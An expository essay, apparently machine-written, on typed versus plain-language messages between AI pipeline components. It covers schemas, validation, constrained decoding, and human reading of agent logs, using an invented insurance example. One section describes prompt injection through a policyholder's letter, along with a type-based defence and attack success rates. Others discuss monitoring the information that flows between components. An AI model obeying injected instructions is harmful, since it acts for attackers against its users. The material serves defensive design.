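# Typed messages and plain-language messages between AI components: what machines can check and what people can read

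## Two kinds of message and two claims about them

Many AI products are pipelines, in which several models and ordinary programs each do part of a task and pass on the result. Researchers also use the term "compound systems", which AIhub's *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (2024) defines by their "multiple interacting components", including repeated calls to models, retrievers (programs that look up documents) and other external tools. A component is any one of these parts, and a message is whatever one component passes to the next in a single step.

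A typed message must have certain fields filled with certain kinds of value, while a free-text message is ordinary language with no required fields. People who build and oversee pipelines claim that free text keeps a pipeline legible to the people responsible for it, and that structure makes a pipeline analyzable. Logically, both claims could be true, or both could be false.

A program may test or route a message, the next model takes it as input, and a person may read it. That person is either a developer looking for a fault or an auditor who wants to know, perhaps months later, why the system did what it did. A form that suits one of these three uses can work badly for another.

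### An insurance-claims pipeline

An invented insurer settles small household claims with four components. The fact extractor, a language model, reads the policyholder's letter, photographs and any invoices, and sets out what happened. The assessor, another language model, decides whether the policy covers the loss and how much the insurer owes. The checker, also a language model, compares that decision with the policy wording and passes it or sends it back. The payer is an ordinary program that transfers the money.

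The extractor's message to the assessor could be a typed record:

```
{
  "claim_id": "C-2041",
  "policy_id": "P-7716",
  "loss_date": "2026-03-03",
  "cause": "burst_pipe",
  "amount_claimed": 4200,
  "currency": "EUR",
  "photos_attached": true
}
```

Or it could be a paragraph:

> Claim C-2041, policy P-7716. The policyholder says that a pipe under her kitchen sink burst on 3 March 2026 while she was at work, and that the water ruined the floor and two cabinets. She claims €4,200 and has sent photographs. The plumber's invoice mentions corrosion around the joint, so the pipe may have been leaking for some time before it gave way.

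If the policy covers sudden bursts but excludes slow leaks, the claim could depend on the sentence about corrosion, which the record has no place for. A program can quickly confirm that the record contains a date and a positive amount, but a simple program can check little about the paragraph except its length. The assessor can work from either, and so can a person, because the record is short and its labels are in English. A typed message becomes hard to read when it gives the cause as "14" and the reader has to look up the code.

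### Schemas and interfaces

The rules for the record make up its schema, a formal description of the fields a message must have and the values each may take. Here the schema might require that the cause be one of six words (burst_pipe, slow_leak, storm, fire, theft, other). The most widely used language for writing such rules is JSON Schema, named after JSON, the text format of the record above. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a working draft for an internet standard, treats a schema as the description of a set of documents and a validator as a program that tests whether a document belongs to that set. A validator must give equal inputs the same result, and only the schema and the input may affect that result. It can therefore check whether "P-7716" has the form of a policy number, but checking whether the insurer ever issued that policy requires a separate lookup, which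 the draft leaves out of scope.

A property is machine-checkable if a validator can decide whether a message has it. Machine-checkability is easy to confuse with narrowness, a different virtue. An interface is narrow if it allows few distinct messages and so lets little information through. If the checker can send the payer only a refusal or an order to pay a whole number of euros from 1 to 10,000, there are 10,001 possible messages, and a single message can carry at most log₂ 10,001 ≈ 13.3 bits, roughly the content of thirteen yes-or-no answers. A schema doesn't always narrow an interface. In Dusseault and colleagues' draft, the schema "true" describes the set of all JSON documents, the largest set a schema can describe, so every JSON document passes.

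Working systems often combine the two forms. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends structured messages between models for reliable parsing and routing, and gives a sample schema. The schema requires a sender, a receiver and one of eight message types, such as "request", "propose" or "failure". It also has a content field that takes any text and a metadata field that takes nearly anything. A short function then turns the whole message back into text for the receiving model. *VST* (2026), a paper on auditable communication between AI agents, traces this practice of putting free content inside a typed message to decades-old agent languages such as KQML.

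*MASBench* (2026), a benchmark for model-driven agents that must cooperate when none of them sees the whole scene, has an optional structured format that replaces the free-form message with three parts: a line with the sender's identity, position, goal and intended action, which the software produces deterministically; a line of observation selected from available evidence; and one short sentence that the language model writes. Guards reject invented quantities and unsupported coordinates. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) notes that even a model that accepts a single text may set a maximum length. Developers can also enforce a schema while the model is writing through constrained decoding, which blocks every next token that would break the schema.

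A schema is only part of an interface, the rule that fixes which messages may pass between two components and what they mean. The computer scientist David Parnas made this point about conventional software in the early 1970s. According to *Information distribution aspects of design methodology* (2016), he held that the connections between the parts of a program are the assumptions the parts make about each other, and that thinking of them as merely the data passed is dangerous. Suppose the extractor reports amounts without sales tax, but the developers of the assessor assumed that tax is included. Every record would pass the validator, but the payments would all be wrong. Free text can have the same problem (the paragraph above doesn't mention tax either), although a writer can add "before tax" without anyone having to change a schema first.

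### Control at the boundaries

Drexler (2019) made a safety case for paying attention to messages in *Reframing Superintelligence*, before most of today's pipelines existed. He concedes that people mostly cannot interpret the inner workings of components produced by deep learning, and that it would be unwise to count on that changing. But he argues that a system made of opaque components need not be opaque as a whole, because people choose what each component receives and what it is trained to do, and can also "shape and monitor information flows among opaque components".

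The argument rests on the principle that information absent from a component's inputs, in training and in use, will be absent from its outputs. Drexler allows that a component can infer some of what it was not given, but only so much. In his example, nobody could infer a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language. The limit holds throughout the system, however the components encode their messages, because a component cannot pass on information it does not have. If the extractor removes the policyholder's name and address, and the assessor has no other source for them, the assessor cannot use either against her. It might still guess her neighbourhood from the address on the plumber's invoice.

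Monitoring applies to the messages that do pass between components. Drexler imagines a system that organizes food production. Its requests to food preparation and delivery services would be unremarkable, but a request to a neurotoxin synthesis service might set off a warning. An observer would need to know only which services the system calls on, not how any of the subtasks gets done.

A developer can no longer infer much about a component's abilities from its job. Drexler expected components to reliably lack abilities far from their tasks, as a vision system would lack theorem-proving, but an extractor built on a general-purpose language model can also write software and discuss insurance law. Components are still limited in what they know about particular cases, since the assessor can't learn from general training what was in this policyholder's letter if nobody passes it on. Drexler also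 did not claim that any of his measures would be sufficient. His later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, observes that multi-component systems have become dominant, and holds that trustworthiness comes from the way tasks and oversight fit together, without a guarantee for every component. If that is right, the messages matter a good deal, since they are where anyone would notice that an unreliable component had gone wrong.

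Drexler does not settle what form the messages should take, and his point about absent information holds for any encoding. For shaping a flow, it tends to be better to have a narrow interface, like the one that lets only a refusal or an amount through to the payer. But monitoring requires messages that a person or program can interpret, and a message cut down to thirteen bits does not include the checker's reason for approving the claim.

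### Language as a universal code

Zhuge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind*, do take a position on the form of messages. They build "societies" of up to 129 models that question one another in plain language. One society of five models answers questions about pictures. An organizer model poses sub-questions to three vision models and, after several rounds, summarizes the conversation. A leader model then reads the summary and picks the answer. This society scored 67.42% on a standard test, against 60.3% for the best individual model in their comparison.

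They call natural language a universal code. With it, developers can add a model, or replace one with a larger one, without changing the interface. A fixed schema also allows replacement, so the main advantage of language is that it can convey information nobody planned for. If the insurer adds a fraud screener that needs to know whether the policyholder was at home, the paragraph already contains that detail, while the record would need a new field.

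Zhuge and colleagues also argue that using natural language for questions and answers makes the system's reasoning easier for human observers to understand and lets human experts join in. This is plausible, but their experiments do not test it. The scores they report measure how well the societies perform tasks such as captioning images or searching video, not how well people understand the conversations. In the picture-answering society, the leader decides from the summary, so a person who follows the whole conversation reads a different text from the one used for the decision and could misunderstand why it was made.

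In *MetaGPT*, Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) doubt that pure natural language suffices for complex work, even though Mingchen Zhuge and Jürgen Schmidhuber worked on both papers. They compare it to the game of telephone, in which a message passes from player to player until little of the original is left. *MetaGPT* simulates a software company and gives each role its own schema and format. For example, the architect gives the engineers an interface design and a sequence diagram, whereas earlier systems had the two roles chat. The system solved 85.9% and 87.7% of the problems in two programming benchmarks at the first attempt. These figures don't isolate the effect of the message format, because the system also divides labour among roles and runs its own code to find errors. Running the code alone added 5.4 percentage points on one of the benchmarks.

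### The two arguments

Spelled out, the argument for free text has four premises.

1. People can read English without a codebook.
2. They can read enough of a pipeline's messages in the time they have.
3. The text states what the sending component relied on.
4. The receiving component acts on the text in the sense a person would take from it.

If all four hold, a pipeline that communicates in free text is legible, meaning that a person can find out from its messages what it did and why. Advocates usually assert only that people can read English. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of how models can communicate, counts immediate readability as the decisive advantage of natural language. But the survey compares natural language with long vectors of numbers, which nobody can interpret without special tools. Readability is a good reason to prefer English to vectors, but a much weaker reason to prefer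 it to the record for claim C-2041.

The argument for structure has three premises.

1. A program can analyze a body of messages only if it works from a known set of possible messages with fixed meanings.
2. Schemas supply such a set, and free text does not.
3. The questions that matter about a pipeline can be put in terms of fields.

It follows that a pipeline needs typed messages to be analyzable, and that with them a program can answer the questions that matter. This argument is a reconstruction. Engineers who recommend schemas more often do so to make pipelines run smoothly, and they tend to assume the benefit for later analysis. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, for example, recommends schemas for parsing and routing.

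Both arguments depend on words that are easy to run together.

| Word | Said of | Meaning | In the claims pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checkable | a property of a message | a validator can decide it | the amount is a positive number |
| Narrow | an interface | it allows few distinct messages | refuse, or pay a whole number of euros |
| Readable | a single message | a person understands it without a codebook or special tool | the paragraph about the kitchen sink |
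| Faithful | a message | it states what the sender in fact relied on and what the receiver in fact acts on | the extractor used the invoice it mentions, and the assessor weighed the corrosion |
| Legible | a pipeline | its messages let a person find out, in the time available, what it did and why | an auditor can learn in an afternoon why the insurer paid C-2041 |
| Analyzable | a pipeline | a program can answer questions about all its messages with a known error rate | a count of last year's payments for slow leaks, with its margin of error |

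Readability is a property of a single message, while legibility is a property of a whole pipeline. Zhuge and colleagues infer the second from the first without distinguishing them. They call their societies of models human-understandable because the members communicate largely in human language, and conclude that the societies' thought processes are "relatively easily analyzed by humans". But every sentence in a conversation among 129 models could be clear, and a reader could still be unable to work out the reason for the outcome in an afternoon. Studies of developers reading traces (a trace is the ordered record of all messages and tool calls in one run) provide some evidence of how far people get in practice.

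*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) separates these ideas when grading the reasoning that a single model writes out before it answers. Its legibility score measures whether a person can follow the text, which the table calls readability. Its coverage score measures whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Text can do well on one and badly on the other. Confused or uninformative reasoning may be easy to follow, and a complete derivation in a foreign language may be impossible to follow until someone translates it. Neither score measures faithfulness, which the paper sets aside because nobody can yet read a model's internal computation well enough to compare it with the text. On hard questions that they had answered correctly, five models averaged between 97% and nearly 100% for legibility and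 between 95% and 99% for coverage. A language model did the grading, and the text it graded was each model's own reasoning, whereas a message from an extractor to an assessor is usually shorter and written for another reader.

The argument for structure has a similar gap, because checkable messages don't guarantee an analyzable pipeline. According to *VST*, current software already imposes types on many individual hand-offs but lacks a replayable record of the whole interaction. Even a complete archive of valid records may not be enough. Suppose the insurer wants to know how many of the burst pipes it paid for last year had been leaking beforehand. Each record passed its validator, but no program can extract the answer from the records because the schema never had a field for it. The plain-language paragraphs may well contain the answer. A language model could sort them into sudden bursts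 and probable leaks, and if someone checked a sample by hand to estimate the model's error rate, the pipeline would be analyzable on that question without a schema.

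## What a program can check in a message

A program can check whether a message belongs to the set of messages an interface allows. This set, L, is a subset of A*, the set of all finite strings of characters, and the program that checks membership is called a validator. An interface also defines what its messages mean, but L does not include this, and most mistakes that get past a validator are mistakes of meaning.

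In the claims pipeline, take the assessor's message to the checker about a storm claim:

```
{
  "claim_id": "C-2107",
  "insured_sum": 40000,
  "decision": "pay",
  "damage_type": "roof",
  "amount": 6800
}
```

The pipeline's software copies the claim number and the insured sum from the insurer's database. The assessor fills in the other three fields by choosing one of three decisions (pay, refuse, or refer to a member of staff), one of eight damage types, and a whole-euro amount from €0 to €49,999. Staff make any payment above the payer's limit of €10,000.

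### From syntax to truth

The simplest check is on syntax. If the assessor leaves out a brace, the text isn't JSON and the validator rejects it. The next check tests each field separately for its type and allowed values. It would reject an amount of "about 6,800", or a damage type of "skylight" if that isn't one of the eight allowed words.

Some errors show up only when a program compares fields. A payment must not exceed the insured sum, and a refusal must carry an amount of zero. JSON Schema can express the refusal rule as a condition, but its standard keywords cannot compare two numbers in the same record, so the payment rule needs a line of ordinary code. Unless the software has copied the insured sum into the message, the program would also have to look up the policy.

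The rule "no payment before a check" applies to a sequence of messages. A payment order looks the same whether or not the checker has seen the claim, so the validator must also read the trace. The allowed set then contains the sequences in which every payment order comes after a message from the checker that passed the same claim for the same amount. A program can still check this easily, since it only has to keep a list of the claims that have passed and their amounts.

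A validator cannot determine from the record whether the storm damaged the roof. The same values in the five fields could describe a ruined roof or an intact one, and a validator must return the same result for the same input, so it will be wrong in one of the two cases no matter how many rules it has. The insurer could compare the claim with weather data for that night, but if the data are right, this would show only that there was a storm.

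Records that satisfy a schema often contain wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models by giving them a text, a question and a schema, then comparing each value in the answer with a reference answer. In one example, the source text supports "country music artist" but a model returned "American country music artist", which any validator would accept as a string. GPT-5.4, which ranked first overall, produced JSON that satisfied the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values matched the reference exactly, and only 46.9% of its records were entirely correct. The best score for individual values was 83.0% on ordinary text, 67.2% on text scanned from documents and 23.7% on long meeting transcripts.

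These figures probably make the models look worse than they are. The scoring gives no credit for "United States" where the reference has "American", or for the right items in the wrong order, and the models ran with reasoning switched off where possible. Singh and colleagues also work for a company whose own model is in the ranking. Still, the gap between 99.3% and 79.8% is too wide to come only from differences in wording or order. They could measure the gap only because people had already prepared the right answers, which an insurer doesn't have when a claim arrives.

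### Reading a component's state from prose

Free text makes even simple checks difficult. In *From Black Box to Data Contract*, Rajagopal, Mendes and Rabinovich describe an agent (a model that takes actions as well as answering) that reports on a hard case. The agent could write that the case "might need escalation" because it is stuck, suggest considering escalation as an optional next step, or say that it has finished and ask whether to escalate. A program that searches for "escalation" or "escalate" finds a match in all three messages, so it can't distinguish them. In the claims pipeline, the program should hold the payment if the assessor is stuck, but not if it has finished.

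A developer can add more phrases to the search, but the model can always use wording the search doesn't cover. The common remedy is to have a second model interpret the first one's message. The second model isn't a validator, because it may classify the same sentence differently from one run to the next. Rajagopal and colleagues also warn that errors build up as each model interprets the previous one's message.

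The UpFormat protocol gives every message a state field with six possible values, including "completed", "failed" and "needsHumanDecision". The language model doesn't fill in this field. In one example, the model outputs whether it can proceed and a confidence score from 0 to 1, and ordinary code uses these to set the state. If the score is below 0.5, the code sends the case to a person, even when the model's output is that it can proceed. Messages also include their own identifier and that of the message they answer, which helps a program check rules about message order.

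A program can now route every case by a fixed rule, but the rule is only as reliable as the confidence figure. Rajagopal and colleagues accept that the same prompt may produce 0.45 on one run and 0.52 on the next. A validator can confirm that 0.52 lies between 0 and 1, but not that the model is right about half the time when it outputs that number. The paper illustrates the protocol with a hiring workflow and leaves measurement to future work.

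### Two ways to enforce a schema

A developer can test a message after the model has written it, or restrict what the model can write in the first place.

The first method is to validate and retry. The model writes freely, and a validator tests the result. If the message fails, the software sends the model an error and asks for another attempt, up to some limit. In UpFormat, the model can also reply that it needs a person or that it can't do the task. This method works for any rule a validator can check, including rules across fields and sequences. It guarantees that no invalid message gets through, but the model may never produce a valid one.

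Constrained decoding works inside the model's generation loop. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) sets out the procedure:

1. Before generation, software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for building valid messages piece by piece.
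2. At each step, it works out which tokens could come next in a valid message, given what the model has written so far. An opening brace is valid at the start of a JSON object, but not halfway through a field's name.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. The model picks from the remaining tokens, and the software repeats the process until the message is complete.

If p(t) is the model's probability for token t, and m(t) is 1 for permitted tokens and 0 for the rest, the model now chooses t with probability

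p′(t) = m(t)·p(t) / Σᵤ m(u)·p(u),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the assessor has reached the damage type and, treating each word as one token, gives "skylight" a probability of 0.6, "roof" 0.2, and the other permitted words 0.2 between them. The software blocks "skylight", and the probability of "roof" rises to 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The record will be valid, and nobody who reads it will know that the assessor favoured a word the schema doesn't have. With validate and retry, "skylight" would have caused an error, and a developer who saw that error often enough might have added the word.

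OpenAI reports that in its own tests, a 2023 model matched complex schemas less than 40% of the time. A newer model trained on schemas reached 93%, and constrained decoding raised that to 100%. Even with constrained decoding, a message can fail to match the schema if the model refuses the request or reaches its length limit before finishing. An OpenAI engineer, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, warned that a confused model can also get stuck producing valid text without ever closing the object.

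The guarantee also covers only the rules that the software implements. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested six constrained-decoding systems on nearly 10,000 schemas, most of them from real software. On a set of hard schemas from public code, OpenAI's system accepted only 9%, but its output was valid for all of those. XGrammar, an open-source system, accepted 69% of the set and gave valid output for 28% of the set. In a separate test suite covering 45 categories of JSON Schema features, XGrammar let through at least one invalid message in 38 categories, while another system, Guidance, did so in one. The results date from early 2025, and these systems change quickly.

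Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the documentation for its Claude models, states that constrained decoding guarantees field types and required fields but supports only part of JSON Schema. According to Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models*, the unsupported parts include limits on numbers and on string length. If the assessor ran on such a service, decoding could ensure that the amount was an integer, but a validator would have to check the limit of 49,999 afterwards. Anthropic's Python library combines the two methods by validating the response after the model has produced it under the constraint.

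*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) shows that a message can fit its schema and still be useless. It reports tests of five small models on 14 hand-made tasks. Without constraints, four of the models each failed the schema on one to three tasks. With either of two constrained-decoding systems, all five passed every time. The constraint completely fixed some errors, such as a price written as text instead of a number. But one task called for a web search and an email, and the smallest model produced only the search, with or without the constraint, because the schema required at least one action, not both. Another model produced both, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Fourteen tasks are too few to estimate precise rates.

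### A controlled study of tool interfaces

A schema might still help an agent do its job if the agent wastes fewer attempts on malformed requests. *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) tested this with an agent that diagnoses software faults by calling tools, such as a log search or a program that runs tests. One group of runs described the tools in prose, a second used JSON Schema, and a third used the same schemas but also answered invalid calls with an error that identified the faulty field. Sigdel and Baral generated the prose and the schemas from the same specification, so that neither contained more information. Schemas often spell out details that hastily written documentation leaves out, and without this control a study could easily credit the format with the benefit of those details.

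They separated three kinds of failure: calls that violate the schema, calls that satisfy it but can't be carried out (for example, because they name a file that doesn't exist), and calls that run successfully but do nothing for the task. To identify the third kind, they wrote out acceptable sequences of calls for each task and counted any valid call that fitted none of them as useless.

| Average number of calls | Prose | Schema | Schema and detailed errors |
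|---|---|---|---|
| Violated the schema | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Valid but impossible to carry out | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Valid but no use for the task | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |

The agent completed none of the tasks under any condition. With schemas, it made 31% fewer invalid calls but more than three times as many useless ones, and the combined total rose slightly, from 6.32 to 6.75. A call counts as useless only if it is valid, so when more calls are valid, more of them can be useless. The increase therefore doesn't mean that schemas made the agent choose worse actions. A simpler reading is that the agent didn't know what to do, and the schemas changed many of its mistakes from a kind that a validator catches to a kind that it doesn't. The detailed errors made no difference to these averages.

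Sigdel and Baral call the study a pilot, and it can't support strong conclusions. They tested one model, tiny by current standards at half a billion parameters, on eight tasks. Each task ran with three random seeds and limits of 3, 5, 8 and 12 steps. Of the 288 runs, they dropped 12 because the model timed out. They had planned to compare success rates under tight limits, but there were no successes to compare. A larger study is needed to find out whether schemas help a capable model finish more tasks, and this design would suit it well.

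### Narrowness, counted in bits

An order to the payer could carry at most 13.3 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of messages allowed. The assessor's three decisions, eight damage types and 50,000 amounts give

3 × 8 × 50,000 = 1,200,000 messages, and log₂ 1,200,000 ≈ 20.2 bits.

The claim number and the insured sum don't count toward the capacity, because the assessor can't control them. The rule that a refusal must carry an amount of zero removes about a third of the combinations, but lowers the capacity by only 0.6 bits. Cutting the damage types from eight to four would lower it by one bit.

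If the assessor instead writes a paragraph of 260 tokens, with a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 100,000²⁶⁰ = 10¹³⁰⁰ possible sequences. The paragraph can therefore carry at most 260 × log₂ 100,000 ≈ 4,300 bits, more than 200 times as much as the record. Sensible English uses only a small part of this capacity, but the maximum still matters for ruling something out, because a component that is malfunctioning or under an attacker's influence might not write sensible English.

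Adding a notes field of up to 260 tokens to the record would restore the 4,300 bits of capacity, even though a validator could still check every record. In theory, an interface can also have low capacity without being checkable. If it allowed only the correct decision for each claim, it would have one permitted message per claim and a capacity of zero bits, but no validator could enforce that rule.

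The calculation applies to a single message. If the checker keeps sending a claim back and the assessor answers ten times, the assessor can pass on about 200 bits in total.

### Types as a barrier to injected instructions

Narrow types can help defend against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the data a language model reads. The model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, and may follow the hidden instructions. The extractor in the claims pipeline reads letters from strangers, and a letter could contain an order to approve the claim. If the extractor passes on a free-text summary, the order may reach the assessor. If it can send only a date, an amount and one of six causes, the message has no field that could hold the order.

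*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a general design. A quarantined agent reads the untrusted material but can't take any actions, and a privileged agent takes the actions without ever seeing the material. Earlier designs of this kind let no content pass from the quarantined agent to the privileged one, which is safe but doesn't work when the right action depends on the material. Jacob and colleagues let through four types of value: integers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values, and choices from a list that the developer has written and vetted. They argue that numbers and truth values can't express a command, and that a vetted list contains none. The quarantined agent may also combine several values in a record or send lists of them, but the lists have a small maximum length because a long enough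 list of numbers could encode text. By the same reasoning, a developer should limit the size of each integer, since a single integer of 1,300 digits can hold as much information as the 260-token paragraph.

They built three agents, each with and without the defence:

- The shopping agent has to choose products whose reviews may contain injected instructions. The quarantined agent turns each review into two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. That allows 121 combinations per review, or about 7 bits. The privileged agent receives the number of reviews and the median scores.
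- The calendar agent arranges meetings by email. The quarantined agent reads the replies and passes on a list of time slots, chosen from a fixed set.
- The bug-fixing agent repairs software from bug reports that anyone can submit. The quarantined agent reports the category of the bug and the places in the code where it may lie. It identifies files by number, so that no text of its own gets through, and the software converts the numbers back into names.

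| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, without and with the defence | Successful attacks, without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8%, 22.4% | 31.7%, 0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0%, 91.0% | 63.0%, 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3%, 45.0% | 98.9%, 0% |

The zeros are expected, since the injected text never reaches the agent that acts. This is a stronger assurance than a filter that has caught every attack so far, because it doesn't depend on anyone foreseeing the wording of the next attack. The defence didn't measurably reduce the performance of two of the agents, but the bug-fixing agent succeeded about a third less often. Jacob and colleagues attribute this drop to the importance of natural-language context in real bug reports. They also needed considerable testing to find a suitable schema for that agent.

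The types in this defence limit the damage a lie can do, but they don't stop lies. Jacob and colleagues don't count false information as an attack, and they acknowledge that an attacker could still get the quarantined agent to pass on misleading values. A dishonest policyholder could persuade the extractor to record a slow leak as a burst pipe, and the record would pass every check. She may get a false cause or an inflated amount recorded, but she can't tell the assessor to ignore the policy wording or approve other people's claims.

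### Descriptions that steer the model

A JSON Schema can describe each field in ordinary language. Validators ignore these descriptions, but the model may read them along with the rest of the schema. Lin (2026), in *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, measured how much they influence the model's answers. She had models sort 48 short workplace messages into four categories by the structure of their argument, for instance a conclusion followed by a reason. The categories had nonsense names like "tomil" and "varek", so a model had to rely on the definitions. Lin tested ten configurations of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, putting the definitions sometimes in the prompt and sometimes in the schema's descriptions.

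Without definitions, most configurations scored near the 25% expected from guessing. Putting definitions only in the schema raised the scores to between 54% and 100%, so the models were using them. Lin then put correct definitions in the prompt but gave each category another category's definition in the schema. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 52.5% to 7.1%, far below guessing, which suggests that it was following the wrong definitions rather than becoming confused. GPT-5.5 without reasoning fell from 100% to 73.3%, whereas GPT-4.1 lost only 2.9 points and GPT-5.4 without reasoning gained 2.5.

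The exact percentages are rough because the test used only 48 items and a single field, and few real schemas contradict their prompts so completely. In additional experiments with several fields, Lin found no reliable effect of where the definitions were placed. Still, the large drops are hard to explain unless some models treat descriptions as instructions.

A schema can change what a pipeline does without changing anything that a validator tests. Lin's correct and swapped schemas allow exactly the same messages, since any of the four labels is valid under both, yet they produce different answers. This is awkward for a definition of checkability based on sets, but the definition still holds because it concerns messages, while the influence of a description lies in how the sender behaves over many cases. If someone at the insurer edits the description of "burst_pipe" from "a sudden escape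 of water" to "any escape of water", the extractor may start recording slow leaks as bursts, and every record will still pass validation.

A developer can detect such an effect only by running the model on cases with known answers. Lin estimates that comparing consistent and conflicting definitions takes fewer than 100 calls per model. She advises developers to keep each definition in one place and generate both the prompt and the schema from it, so the two can't conflict.

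## How much people learn from reading the messages

Some mistakes that get past a validator are obvious to a person. Anyone who reads the extractor's paragraph about claim C-2041 will notice the corroded pipe joint. The argument for free text assumes that people can read English without a codebook and can get through enough of a pipeline's messages in the time they have. Researchers who build debugging tools have watched people try to read such messages, mostly in systems that browse the web or repair software. Their results support the first assumption fairly well. Whether the second holds depends on how long the run is and what people want to find out.

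### The length of a run

For *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) interviewed five developers at Microsoft who had built pipelines of AI agents. To understand a run, the developers usually saved every message to one text file and read it afterwards. A single task could produce 50 to 100 messages or more, most of which contained a lot of text. Some messages, such as the output of a script that an agent had written, were hard to interpret even alone, and interpretation became harder as conversations got longer and involved more agents.

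The same team then studied two failed runs of Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which an orchestrator makes a plan and gives instructions to four other agents. One browses the web, one opens files, one writes code and one runs it. The first task was to find the New York Yankees player with the most walks in the 1977 season and give his number of at bats. The agents took 71 messages to reach a wrong answer, and the log came to 6,368 words. The second task, about the birthplaces of American presidents, took 90 messages and 7,230 words. The messages averaged 80 to 90 words, a little longer than the paragraph for claim C-2041. But a person reading 250 words a minute would need 25 minutes to read the first log once and 29 minutes to read the second.

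Six people with computer science backgrounds had 15 minutes to look for the errors in each of these logs. They read one log in AGDebugger, a tool that lets the user rewind a run, edit a message and see what happens next. They read the other in a version without these features. With the full tool, they read for about ten minutes before trying an edit.

The participants can hardly have read everything closely, but they still found plausible faults. In the baseball run, the web agent misread the table of statistics, the orchestrator's instructions left out necessary steps such as sorting the table, and the agents often fell back on a famous player from the 1977 team. Epperson and colleagues judged the descriptions of errors equally good with either version of the tool, although five of the six participants preferred the full one. A capable reader can evidently get a fair idea of what went wrong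 in a run of this length by reading alone.

Some runs are far longer. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) cites averages for different coding agents that range from 23,000 to 1.2 million tokens per run. At three-quarters of a word per token, 1.2 million tokens would take about 60 hours to read. Much of that text is repeated, because agents often send the model the same standard instructions at every step, but a reader first has to work out which parts are new.

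The claims pipeline is small by comparison. Suppose a typical claim produces 12 messages of 80 words each. An auditor could read them all in about four minutes. If the insurer settles 300 claims a day, reading a single day's messages would take about 19 hours. An auditor with one free afternoon could look into a disputed claim but could not find out how the pipeline had treated that day's customers, even though the text is equally readable in both cases. The insurer could have a model read the messages, but then the auditor would be relying on the model's accuracy as well.

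### Understanding a run and finding its fault

Hutter and Pradel tested separately whether people could tell what happened in a coding agent's run and whether they could tell why it failed. Their twelve participants were six computer science students and six doctoral candidates. Half used AgentStepper, a debugger that shows the run as a conversation, uses a language model to summarize each event in a sentence, and displays every change to the code. The other half read the raw logs in an ordinary code editor.

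In the comprehension task, participants had 25 minutes to answer 14 questions about a run in which an agent was adding income tracking to a personal-finance program. The agent had got stuck and kept making the same edit. Some questions asked for details, such as which software packages the agent installed, and others asked about its goals and the main difficulties. The median score was 64% with raw logs and 67% with the debugger. In each of two further tasks, participants had 12 minutes to find a bug in the agent's own software that had made the run fail. They succeeded in 2 of 12 attempts with raw logs and in 6 of 10 with the debugger. (Hutter and Pradel left out one participant in the debugger group who already knew the two agents.)

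The comprehension scores are good evidence that people can read this material. With no special tool, the typical participant answered nearly two-thirds of the questions about an unfamiliar system. But in both groups, people who already knew how such agents work generally scored higher, so comprehension depended on more than knowing English.

One of the bugs suggests why understanding the messages was often not enough to find the fault. An agent called RepairAgent proposed a correction to a program, and the tool that should have applied it returned a readable success message, but the code had not changed. AgentStepper's users were better placed to find this bug because they could also see the state of the code after each step.

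In *DiLLS*, Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with 12 people who had developed multi-agent systems. Each person had 20 minutes to diagnose each of two failed runs of Magentic-One, using a chronological log for one and the DiLLS tool for the other. DiLLS arranges a run in three layers. The top layer shows the plans that the system tried and the steps in each plan, with labels such as "completed" or "failed". The middle layer has short summaries of what the agents did in each step, and the bottom layer has the original log entries.

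| Tool and measure | With the log | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| AgentStepper: median comprehension score | 64% | 67% |
| AgentStepper: successful attempts to find a bug | 2 of 12 | 6 of 10 |
| AgentStepper: average frustration, out of 7 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| DiLLS: average number of failures reported per person | 2.25 | 3.67 |
| DiLLS: average confidence, out of 5 | 3.42 | 4.50 |
| DiLLS: share of failures that all three people assigned to a run reported | 20% | 58% |

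These are small studies. Hutter and Pradel report a statistically significant difference for each of the two bugs, but each result was one success in six against three in five. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for such small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.24, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. The difference in frustration is large and could matter to someone who reads logs every day, but it doesn't show that they find more faults.

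The DiLLS figures have a different weakness, which is that the study had no list of the real failures to check participants' answers against. Sheng and colleagues asked participants to point to evidence for each failure they reported, which should have discouraged guesses. But DiLLS gets many of its labels by prompting the agents' own model to assess its progress. If the model labels a step "failed", three people who see the label may all confidently report that step even if the model was wrong. One participant did notice that the model had counted a step as progress although the agents had found only an article they already had. The rise in agreement from 20% to 58% could therefore mean that people understood the runs better, or that they relied on the same labels.

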